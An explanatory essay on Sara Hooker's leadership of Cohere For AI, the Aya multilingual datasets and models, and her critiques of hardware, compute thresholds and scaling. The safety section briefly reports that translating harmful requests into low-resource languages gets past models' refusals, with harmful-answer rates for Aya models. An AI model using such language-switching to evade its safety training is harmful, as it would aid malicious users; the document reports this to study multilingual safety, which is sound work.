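# Sara Hooker's leadership of Aya and the research philosophy of Cohere For AI

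## Sara Hooker, Cohere For AI and the Aya project

Sara Hooker is a computer scientist who led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the company Cohere, from its opening in June 2022 until 2025. The lab changed its name to Cohere Labs in April 2025. While there, Hooker started Aya, an open collaboration that has produced datasets and language models for dozens of languages that most AI systems handle poorly. She tied Aya to a wider argument about who gets to do AI research and how strongly access to computing hardware determines which ideas succeed.

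### Language models and low-resource languages

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots run on such models. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, numbers that training adjusts step by step until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The Aya models released under Hooker have between 8 billion and 35 billion parameters. Researchers measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text, so the largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

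A model that has only been through this first stage will continue a text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. In instruction tuning, developers train it further to follow requests, using pairs that each contain a request and a good answer. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) gives "Write a recipe from the following list of ingredients" as a typical request. Good pairs are expensive because people have to write or check them, and hardly any exist in most languages. Hooker called this kind of data "gold dust" in an interview with VentureBeat.

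A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training models, however many people speak it. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) sorts languages into classes from 0 to 5 by how much material each has in two catalogues of language data and in Wikipedia. Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish are in class 5. Gujarati, with tens of millions of speakers, is in class 1 alongside Luxembourgish, which has a few hundred thousand. Kurdish and Sinhala are in class 0. Üstün and colleagues concede that a single scale cannot describe every language adequately, and use it mainly to group their results.

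### From Google Brain to Cohere For AI

Hooker was working as an analyst in the San Francisco Bay Area when she discovered machine learning, and she helped found Delta Analytics, a group whose volunteers do data work for nonprofits. In 2017 she moved to Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. According to VentureBeat's *Google Brain alum to helm new nonprofit AI research lab*, her research there dealt with training models that are interpretable, compact, fair and robust. While there, she also wrote her essay on the "hardware lottery", her term for a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software. Kahn (2022), in *Expanding access to cutting edge A.I. might be the key to resolving*, reports that she also helped set up Google's research lab in Ghana, the first of its kind in Africa.

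Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019 to build large language models and sell access to them. Two years earlier, Gomez and Zhang had helped start for.ai, a loose group of friends, classmates and engineers who wanted to bring beginners in AI research together with experienced researchers. Cohere revived the idea in June 2022 with a company's resources, and Gomez and Frosst asked Hooker to run the new lab. In the launch announcement from Cohere For AI (2022), she said the lab aimed to change "how, where, and by whom research is done".

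When VentureBeat asked Hooker where she hoped the lab would be in a year or two, she said "the metric of success" would be one talented engineer joining an educational programme from a part of the world where there was no access.

Hiring followed the same idea. Fortune reported in March 2025 that the lab had made a big bet on recruiting beyond a handful of top cities such as London and San Francisco. By then its senior research staff worked from Germany, Denmark, the United States, Brazil and Colombia. Hooker defended the policy as good for results as well as fair. She told Kahn that people assume a lab gives up some progress by hiring across many places, but "It is completely the opposite." In her view, the big companies' research departments hire the people who used to fill the academic labs, and those people then all work in the same way.

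Kahn reports no measurement to support that claim, which was unproven at the time. The geographic reach was also limited, since none of the five countries is in Africa or Asia, which later supplied 86% of all contributions to Aya, according to Singh and colleagues.

### Staff, volunteers, scholars and grants

The lab's small paid research staff worked with a much larger community of outsiders. Anyone could apply to join, and membership was free. Cohere Labs now puts the community at 4,500 members in 150 countries. Members brought their own research questions and found collaborators. Cohere Labs' *Open Science Initiative* describes one such team, with members in Canada, the United States, India and Egypt, who asked whether language models that give biased answers also show bias in the reasoning they write out beforehand. They tested five models, found only a weak correlation between the two,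 and had their paper accepted at a conference on language modelling in 2025.

Hooker told Kahn that community members could work on approaches quite unlike Cohere's own, including symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by logical rules instead of using neural networks. The only requirement was that they publish the code for whatever they built. She acknowledged that openly published AI software could help people who spread misinformation or commit fraud, and wanted the lab to be a place to discuss that risk.

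The Aya Dataset paper has 33 authors. Fourteen listed the Cohere For AI community as their affiliation, six listed Cohere, four listed the Cohere For AI lab, and nine came from universities and other institutions. Community members could also belong to a university. In the companion paper on the model, for example, Zheng-Xin Yong listed both Brown University and the community.

The Scholars Program offered a way into paid research. The first cohort worked full-time from January to August 2023, each scholar on a project with experienced researchers and access to Cohere's large-scale computing. Applicants needed no particular degree. According to Datanami, the only condition for selection was that they had never published a machine learning paper, which is unusual for a research post. Hooker advertised the next round on a mailing list for women in machine learning, calling the programme an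 "alternative point of entry" to research on language (Hooker, 2023, *Cohere For AI Scholars Program*). The programme has taken three cohorts since 2023, according to Cohere Labs. It takes only a few people at a time, whereas the community could take in thousands but did not pay them.

The lab offered Catalyst Grants to organisations with their own projects. The grants give academic partners, civic institutions and other groups with a public purpose free use of Cohere's API, through which software sends requests to the company's models. A grant lets a university use a model that Cohere has already trained, but does not provide the compute to train a new one.

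### What "nonprofit" meant

Nearly every account from Hooker's years calls Cohere For AI a nonprofit. The word can mean a separate legal body with its own board and accounts or, more loosely, a department that its parent company does not expect to earn money. The looser sense is much better documented for the lab.

VentureBeat reported at the launch that the lab would rely on Cohere for resources and funding, with "a distinct separation" to protect its independence. In *AI startup Cohere launches a nonprofit research lab* (2022), TechCrunch predicted that researchers wary of corporate ties would be sceptical, since Cohere had by then raised $170 million from investors and trained its models on Google's hardware. Hooker replied that it was up to the lab to prove that it "won't turn to venture". Kahn cited the precedent of OpenAI, which also began as a nonprofit with unusual ideas about organising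 research but by 2022 was a for-profit company closely tied to Microsoft.

The lab's legal form is less clear. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Cohere*, a partner page written in the company's voice, makes the strongest claim, calling Cohere For AI "a registered non-profit", but does not say in which country it is registered. Neither the launch announcement nor the 2022 press reports mention a register or a separate board. Other documents place the lab inside the company. Cohere's *We're building the future of language AI* lists Hooker among the company's leaders as "VP Cohere For AI", next to the vice presidents for finance and marketing. The lab's researchers gave Cohere e-mail addresses on their papers. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*, a 2025 news report, uses the phrase "non-profit research division", and a Cohere job advertisement calls the lab "the dedicated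 research arm of Cohere".

Cohere Labs has since dropped the word "non-profit" from its profile on Hugging Face, the site where it publishes its models. In April 2025 its *Exploring the unknown, together* introduced the lab as "Cohere's non-profit research lab". By June 2026 it had shortened this to "Cohere's research lab".

In practice, Cohere For AI looks like a research department that gave its results away, though a registered body may have existed. Neither Hooker nor Cohere named another funder that could have kept it going if the company had stopped paying. This matters for her argument about compute, because the lab that was supposed to widen access to research got its own compute from a venture-funded company.

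### Aya and its releases to March 2025

The Aya project began in January 2023. Aya means "fern" in Twi, a language of Ghana, and the project used the fern, which grows in barren ground, as a symbol of endurance and resourcefulness. Volunteers wrote and corrected prompts and answers in their own languages, and the lab tuned its models on this work and on much larger amounts of translated and adapted data.

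Singh and colleagues report that 2,997 people registered on the Aya project's website. Cohere and the press usually describe them as 3,000 researchers from 119 countries, though Üstün and colleagues give 110 countries. "Contributors" is a better word than "researchers", because anyone fluent in a language could register, even with no background in AI.

Four rounds of releases followed under Hooker. The figures below come from the two Aya papers and from three of Cohere Labs' model cards, the technical descriptions that accompany each download: *Model Card for Aya-23-35B*, *Aya Expanse 32B* and *Aya Vision 32B*.

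| Date | Release | Size | Languages | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Aya 101 (model) and Aya Dataset | 13 billion parameters; 204,114 pairs of request and answer | 101 (model); 65 (dataset) | Yes |
| May 2024 | Aya 23 | 8 and 35 billion parameters | 23 | No |
| October 2024 | Aya Expanse | 8 and 32 billion parameters | 23 | No |
| March 2025 | Aya Vision, for text and images | 8 and 32 billion parameters | 23 | No |

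On its Aya page, Cohere Labs describes Aya Expanse as "mastering 101 languages", but that is the figure for Aya 101. The Aya Expanse model card lists 23 languages by name. Cohere's documentation page *Aya Expanse* also gives 23, as did SiliconANGLE's *Cohere announces Aya Expanse multilingual AI model family for researchers* (2024) on the day of the release.

The first Aya model, released in February 2024, covered 101 languages. Üstün and colleagues class 51 of them as lower-resourced, including Hausa, Igbo and Nyanja. Aya models released from May 2024 onwards covered only 23 of the 101. These include Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian, Persian and Vietnamese, but no language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

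All of these models have open weights, so anyone may download the trained parameters and run or adapt the model on their own machines. Permitted uses depend on the licence, and a model can have open weights without its training data being public. The lab released Aya 101 and the Aya Dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. From Aya 23 on, it used Cohere's *C4AI CC BY NC License*, which prohibits any use "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation" and adds an acceptable-use policy. Users must also provide their contact details before downloading these later models. A start-up in Nairobi could build a paid service on Aya 101, but would need a separate agreement with Cohere to build one on Aya Expanse.

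The base model changed along with the licence. Aya 101 is a tuned version of mT5, a multilingual model that Google had already made public. Aya 23 and Aya Expanse build on Command, Cohere's commercial model family, and Aya Vision adds an image-processing component to Aya Expanse. Around the release of Aya Vision, the lab also made Aya models available for free on WhatsApp because so many people in Africa use it, Hooker told Fortune.

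Hooker makes three claims in support of this work. Compute and the hardware that supplies it have too much influence on which research succeeds. AI developers leave out most of the world's languages and, as a result, most of the people who speak them. Open collaboration across borders and outside the large companies can help with both problems.

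## Hooker's critique of hardware, compute and scaling

In a 2020 essay, Hooker argued that one research idea can win over a better one because it suits the available hardware. In a 2024 essay, she opposed laws that treat a model's training compute as a measure of its danger. In a later essay, she argued that scaling, or improving models by adding parameters, data and compute, is becoming a weaker source of progress.

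### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea's success or failure is poor evidence of its merit, because a different idea might have succeeded on different hardware.

Her main example is the deep neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. It passes numbers through many layers, and most of its computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Researchers had most of the necessary parts long before the method worked well. Backpropagation, the procedure for computing how to adjust each parameter, dates from 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, a design for images. The field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

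Hooker attributes much of the delay to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU fetches data from memory through a single channel and works through instructions one at a time, whereas matrix multiplication requires many simple calculations at once. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s, but mostly for Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suited rule-based AI. The few machines better suited to neural networks did not last because they had no consumer market.

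The solution was the graphics chip (GPU), developed for video games, which performs many simple calculations in parallel. In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This history is good evidence that a sound idea can look like a failure for decades, but weaker evidence that inferior ideas win, since neural networks eventually prevailed. It also does not separate the effect of hardware from other causes, because large collections of labelled images appeared in the same years as GPU training. Hooker stresses that a breakthrough needs many conditions to hold at once, and she concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

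Hooker expected hardware to put unusual research ideas at a growing disadvantage. For decades general-purpose chips improved so predictably that specialised ones were rarely worth developing. As that improvement slowed, manufacturers began designing chips around the matrix multiplications in existing neural networks. A new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers favour uses that already have customers. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to capture how the parts of an object fit together. Barham and Isard found in 2019 that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Specialised hardware clearly disadvantages unusual designs, though nobody knows whether capsule networks would otherwise have been the better approach.

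*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so helping create a market for those chips. Hooker had already noted one such case, the first chips built for sparse networks, in which many parameters are zero. But sparse networks are a version of the dominant approach that needs less computation. Hooker is concerned with ideas that have no commercial use yet, and she wants sustained public and private funding for them. She also wants software that shows researchers how their methods perform on different chips.

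Hooker already doubted in the 2020 essay that scaling could continue. She cited an image-recognition network whose newer version had almost twice as many parameters as the older one but was less than two percentage points more accurate. She compared pursuing human-level intelligence through scaling to building "a ladder to the moon". The comparison has aged badly, because the leading models of 2026 are still deep neural networks and can do far more than those of 2020. Hooker did acknowledge that such networks might be the way forward.

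### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

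By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word): two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the European threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". When she wrote the paper, in July 2024, no deployed model had passed the US threshold, and neither the US nor the EU had justified the number it chose.

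Her central objection is that the number of operations used to train a model does not measure what it can do or how safely it behaves. Two models trained with the same number fall into the same legal category even if only one has had safety training. Developers can also make a model much more capable after training by letting it reason step by step, sampling several answers and keeping the best, or connecting it to a search tool. These methods add little or nothing to that number. Hooker notes that search tools matter especially for biological and cyber risks, which depend on up-to-date knowledge.

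How to count compute is also open to dispute. One developer may continue training a model that another has released. A "mixture of experts" uses only some of its parameters for any given input, and the rules did not specify whether to count the compute for all of them. A product may combine several models that each fall below the threshold. The American order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. One biological model had already exceeded that threshold sixfold, but in Hooker's view it did not pose a clearly greater risk than earlier ones.

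To justify a particular compute threshold, lawmakers would need to know how much compute it takes for dangerous abilities to appear. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of past models, predict a model's pretraining loss, or its average error at guessing the next token. They are much less reliable for specific abilities. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities have not. Researchers also often fit the formulas to fewer than 100 models.

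Hooker also objects that a single compute threshold for all models could penalise developers who serve many languages. The languages in a multilingual model share its capacity, so it needs more compute to match a single-language model in each of them. Aya is unlikely to be affected, because its largest model under Hooker had 35 billion parameters and would have needed about 48 trillion training tokens to cross the European threshold.

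She proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. Regulators would rank each year's models and examine the top 5 to 10%. The ranking would use an index that combines compute, tests for the specific risks that concern a government, and some measure of general performance. Regulators could rank biological models separately from general-purpose ones.

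This would catch a small but dangerous model that a compute rule misses. But developers could not know before training whether their model would fall in the top group, because that depends on what others release. A fixed percentage would also lead to the same number of inspections whether most of a year's models are harmless or dangerous.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who work on AI governance, published the main defence of thresholds in 2024. They argue that compute is the most suitable first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. They say that passing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should determine any further measures. Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that regulators should not rely on it alone.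 The remaining disagreement is about dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter would not select for testing.

President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but California used the same 10²⁶ figure in a law on frontier AI later that year. The European rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission can revise their compute threshold and can also designate a model below it on other grounds, including test results and number of users. The Act's recitals include compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data in the total, which addresses part of Hooker's complaint about what the total leaves out.

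### Small models that beat large ones

The essay on thresholds is compatible with the one on the hardware lottery, although the latter gives access to suitable machines a large role in determining success. Hardware can limit which ideas researchers get to test, but compute is still a poor guide to the quality of the models they build.

Hooker supports her argument about quality mainly by comparing models. Aya 23 8B "easily outperforms" BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, with 4.5% of its parameters. Meta's Llama-3 8B likewise beats Falcon 180B. However, a model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a small model can use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on enough tokens.

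| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Aya 23 8B | 8 billion | Not published | Unknown |

Llama-3 8B has about 4% of Falcon's parameters but used about 19% of its compute, because Meta trained it on more than four times as much text. It used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, which is 22 times its size. Aya 23 8B would have matched BLOOM's compute after training on about 8 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its generation. The Falcon comparison therefore supports Hooker's claim about compute, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest, while the BLOOM comparison shows only that parameter count is a poor guide.

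The models were also released at different times. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. Aya 23 came out almost two years after BLOOM, so at the central rate a developer in 2024 could have matched BLOOM with about a seventh of its compute. Llama-3 came out only about seven months after Falcon, which would reduce the compute needed by a little under half, so Llama-3's advantage is larger than the average trend would explain.

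Small models can also benefit from compute that their own totals don't include. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which itself took compute to train. Hooker lists distillation among the techniques that reduce the need for compute and cites the Aya 23 paper as an example.

Hooker also examined two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%, which is strong evidence that developers learned to get more from a given size. A growing number of larger models also scored below the best small one, but this finding is weaker because it compares the best small model with every large one, including the bad ones. A fairer test holds the data and methods constant. When Meta released 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter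 Llama-3 models together, the larger one did better on standard tests.

### Is scaling dying?

Hooker used the same evidence to make a forecast in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay on SSRN, a site for working papers. The essay repeats the comparisons with Falcon and BLOOM and the argument that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. This time, she directs the criticism at technology companies' investment strategy. Dubach (2026), who was following AI spending as an investor, noted in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* in January that Hooker's essay appeared as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to GPU infrastructure. Dubach wrote that Hooker was either early to an important insight or "about to be very publicly wrong".

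*Is AI progress slowing down?* had already called it premature to declare model scaling dead. It describes a shift towards "inference scaling", in which models do more computation on each task when people use them. This supports Hooker's point that measuring only training compute leaves out a great deal. But inference scaling moves the demand for chips from training to use rather than removing it.

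The most useful evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of pretraining loss and proposed using that measure to set shared limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of capability.

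That is close to what Hooker argued in 2024. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed some of the most capable models of 2026. The European threshold is ten times lower and may still catch them, since Kaplan gives only an upper limit. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, and noted that the figures include training after the main run. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

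Kaplan's figures also support Hooker's doubts about pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against 149. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Instead of a single limit, Anthropic proposes combining tests of a finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and its role in building new AI systems. Hooker's index of several risk measures follows the same reasoning. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers loss "directionally much better than just compute".

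Anthropic's experience counts against Hooker's argument that scaling is dying. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that money pays for serving customers, but research also needs a lot of compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments.

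Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46%, and doubling compute alone speeds it up by about 37%. These figures depend on estimated exponents, but in any model of this kind, a laboratory with many ideas and few chips will fall behind one with plenty of both.

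Some algorithmic improvements also work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures: a mixture of experts might save only a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs could test such a method and wrongly discard it.

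Hooker is right that compute thresholds miss some of the models they are meant to catch, and that much of the recent progress came from better methods. Neither point shows that compute has stopped mattering or that small laboratories can now compete with large ones. If better methods depend on expensive experiments, her 2020 argument about unequal access to hardware is stronger than her later argument about the end of scaling.

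### The low-resource double bind

In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) argue that compute is scarcest where training data are also scarce. The title refers to speakers of low-resource languages facing both shortages at once. Hooker co-wrote the paper at Google, before Cohere For AI existed.

To show the overlap, Ahia and colleagues grouped 22 languages by how much data each has. They matched each language to the country with the most speakers and found the price of one gigabyte of mobile data there as a share of monthly income. Languages with less data tended to be matched to countries where mobile data costs more relative to income. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the price of mobile data is only a proxy for access to technology in general, and one country cannot represent every speaker of a language.

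The experiment tested whether models for such languages could be much smaller without getting worse. The team trained models with 60 million parameters each to translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and, for comparison, German. The text came from religious magazines of the Jehovah's Witnesses. In one version of the experiment, every language had the same 200,000 sentence pairs, so that differences in data could not explain the results. During training, the team used magnitude pruning to remove between 50% and 98% of each model's weights, starting with those closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least.

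With up to 80% of their weights removed, the models kept at least 95% of their score on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. At 90% and above, scores fell sharply, especially for rare kinds of sentence. Yet human raters who judged 500 pairs of translations showed no clear preference for the full models over those with 90% of the weights removed. On a scale from 1 to 6, Hausa translations of common sentences scored 4.85 with the pruned model and 4.77 with the full one.

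More surprisingly, when training data were limited, the models with 90% of their weights removed generally did better than the full ones on unfamiliar text such as software manuals, web pages and translations of the Quran. Ahia and colleagues suggest that a large model trained on little data memorises the peculiarities of its training text, and that pruning prevents this. On the least typical German training sentences, the full model scored 62 and the pruned one 25, but on atypical sentences that neither had seen, the pruned model scored slightly higher. With about ten times as much German data, the pruned model's advantage on unfamiliar text disappeared.

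These pruning results are better evidence for Hooker's claim that bigger is not always better than the comparison of Aya 23 with BLOOM, because the architecture and data stay the same and only the number of remaining weights changes. However, they apply to small translation models trained on little data, not to language models with billions of parameters. Pruning also starts from a full-size model, so it reduces the compute needed to run the model but not to train it. Even that reduction depends on software or chips that can skip the missing weights, and Hooker had said in 2020 that existing hardware did not support this kind of pruning. The researchers chose Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa because they are among the African languages with the most translated text, so the results may not hold for languages with only a few thousand translated sentences.

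## The case for underrepresented languages and open collaboration

Hooker's statements and the Aya papers imply a four-step account of how the project would reach its aim, though she did not set it out in any one document. First, language models serve few languages well, which makes them less useful and less safe. Second, fluent speakers can supply examples that the web lacks. Third, those examples produce a better model. Fourth, open release spreads the work and pushes other labs to follow.

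### The language gap and safety

Cohere Labs' *Policy Primer* (2024), written for governments, names three harms of the "language gap" in AI. People may lose out as economies come to depend on models that do not cover their language. Models spread North American and Anglo-centric viewpoints at the expense of other cultures. Gaps in language coverage also make every model less safe, because malicious users can exploit them.

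The number of speakers explains little of the gap. Swahili has 200 million speakers but too little digitised text for AI models to learn from, according to Stanford University (2025), while Welsh has far fewer speakers but is better supplied. Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance* counts 5,235 research papers per million speakers for Irish, 63 for English and 1.5 for Hausa. Speakers of neglected languages also pay more for slower service because models split their text into more tokens, as Singh and colleagues note.

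The safety argument is that developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly in English, so the refusals can fail in other languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites several studies in which translating a harmful request into an underrepresented language was enough to get past them. *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three open models favour a safe answer over a harmful one, and found the preference much weaker in lower-resource languages. Those models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the result may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

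*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024. The gap in safety research between English and other languages grew over those years, and even widely used languages other than English received little attention. Four of the five authors had worked on Aya and so had a stake in the finding, but other researchers can check a count of publications.

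Tests of Aya complicate the lab's claim that poor language coverage makes models unsafe. When researchers asked Aya 101 for help with harmful acts, human judges rated 89–90% of its answers in Arabic, English and Hindi as harmful. GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated 65% of answers in Zulu and 71% in Scottish Gaelic as harmful. Üstün and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the model being less able to give correct, usable answers in those languages. A model is dangerous in a language when it is more capable there than its safety training can handle, so adding languages without safety training can increase the risk.

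The lab found a way to provide that training. Researchers gave an early Aya model an instruction to refuse harmful requests, collected its refusals in many languages, and trained the final model on them without the instruction. Harmful answers fell to between 4% and 11% in the three languages that people judged, while scores on general tests dropped by 0.2 to 3.2 points. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), however, safety training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. One possible reason for the difference is that Aya's base model had already been trained on text in all the languages concerned.

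### What volunteers contributed

In *Prioritize Inclusion*, her outlook for 2024, Hooker complained that when datasets include languages of the Global South at all, the text is almost always translated from English or another Western European language. Aya asked fluent speakers to write original text instead.

Contributors worked through a website, which 46% of users reached through a mobile browser. They could write a new request and answer, correct an existing pair, or rate other people's work. Many of the pairs to correct were samples from 19 public datasets that a machine translation model had translated into 114 languages and dialects. The lab kept a corrected pair only if the edits totaled at least five characters, and included a language only if it had at least 50 contributions.

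Of the 65 languages in the Aya Dataset, 31 are low-resource. Contributors wrote 138,844 of its 204,114 prompt-and-answer pairs from scratch and produced the rest by editing existing ones, mostly each other's. Editing lengthened the answers by 25% on average, which was useful for training a chatbot because older datasets were full of very short answers.

Contributions were very uneven, with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. One person wrote all of the Zulu and another all of the Sindhi, so the data in each of those languages reflects one person's knowledge and style. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything. The average contributor was active for five days. One contributor submitted 3,684 entries that split a passage of text in two and contained no request. Peer review and a quality score, which the lab introduced halfway through, caught some of these problems, but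 peer review cannot work in a language with one contributor.

Two methods that took less labor per pair produced the much larger Aya Collection, which has 513 million pairs in 114 languages. Fluent speakers wrote templates (fixed phrasings with blanks) that turn existing datasets into requests and answers. For example, a template can turn thousands of news articles and their headlines into requests to write a headline. The lab also machine-translated 19 datasets into 101 languages. People individually wrote or edited about 0.04% of the pairs in the collection.

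### Aya 101 against earlier models

To build Aya 101, the lab tuned mT5 on 25 million samples. Pairs written by volunteers made up 10% of the final mix, with each repeated about 12 times. Machine-translated text made up 70%, including translations of answers that Cohere's Command model had written in English. Hooker had criticised this reliance on translation, but the volunteers had written far too little to replace it.

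Üstün and colleagues compared Aya 101 with mT0, which uses the same base model, and with BLOOMZ, a tuned version of the much larger BLOOM. They also trained mT0x, a version of mT0 with data extended to Aya's 101 languages. The table gives average accuracy on four kinds of task that none of the models had been tuned on, and on multiple-choice exam questions in 26 or more languages.

| Model | Parameters | Languages in tuning | Unseen tasks | Exam questions |
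|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 176 billion | 46 | 65.5% | Not reported |
| mT0 | 13 billion | 46 | 72.9% | 31.5% |
| mT0x | 13 billion | 101 | 65.8% | 30.8% |
| Aya 101 | 13 billion | 101 | 73.9% | 37.3% |

The comparison with mT0x is the most informative because the two models share a base model and languages and differ only in their tuning data. Aya's data raised accuracy on unseen tasks by eight points. The gain over mT0 was one point, although Aya 101 covered more than twice as many languages. The exam scores show that all these models were weak, since random guessing among four options gives 25%.

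In open-ended conversation, human judges preferred Aya 101 to both mT0 and mT0x in 77% of comparisons on average. But mT0 was easy to beat because its answers averaged 49 characters, compared with 310 for Aya's. The judges also reported that Aya's answers contained repetition, grammatical mistakes and factual errors. All seven languages in the test were well-resourced ones such as French, Hindi and Russian, so the results are little evidence of how well Aya works for the people it was meant to help most.

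Translation tests covered far more of the lower-resourced languages. Aya 101 beat mT0x by 47% in these languages, a larger gain than in the other languages. Most of that improvement appeared when the lab added machine-translated data, so much of it probably came from the translation model.

The volunteers' own contribution is harder to isolate. Adding their pairs to the other data improved open-ended answers. But when the lab raised the pairs' share of the mix to 25%, the model generally did worse than it did with more templated or translated data. Üstün and colleagues blame repetition, because the model saw each pair more than 30 times. On this evidence, Aya's data as a whole produced a better model, but text from fluent speakers was too scarce to account for most of the gain.

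Larger models also did better with the same data, with accuracy on unseen tasks rising from 45.9% at 1.2 billion parameters to 73.9% at the full 13 billion. Üstün and colleagues suspected that even 13 billion was far too few for 101 languages. Hooker, a co-author, argued in the same year that bigger models are not always better, but her own team's results support using larger models to serve many languages.

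### From 101 languages to 23

At the launch of Aya 101 in February 2024, Hooker called it "a bandaid for the wider issue", according to Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field*. She said one unsolved problem was that models adapt badly to languages missing from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This problem had already led the lab to leave Wolof out of Aya 101. Volunteers wrote enough Wolof for the dataset, but mT5, the base model, had not been pretrained on the language.

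Three months later, *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) gave two reasons for covering fewer languages. One was the "curse of multilinguality", the problem that many languages must share one model's capacity. The other was that mT5, which the paper dates to 2019, was outdated, while the newer Command models had been pretrained on only 23 languages. The lab therefore chose those 23, which are spoken by about half the world's population.

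For those languages the improvement was large, as these percentages from Aryabumi and colleagues show:

| Test | Aya 101 (13 billion) | Aya 23 (8 billion) | Aya 23 (35 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, 14 languages | 41.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 |
| School mathematics, 7 languages | 8.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| Harmful answers to malicious requests, 6 languages | 84.0 | 51.9 | 26.2 |

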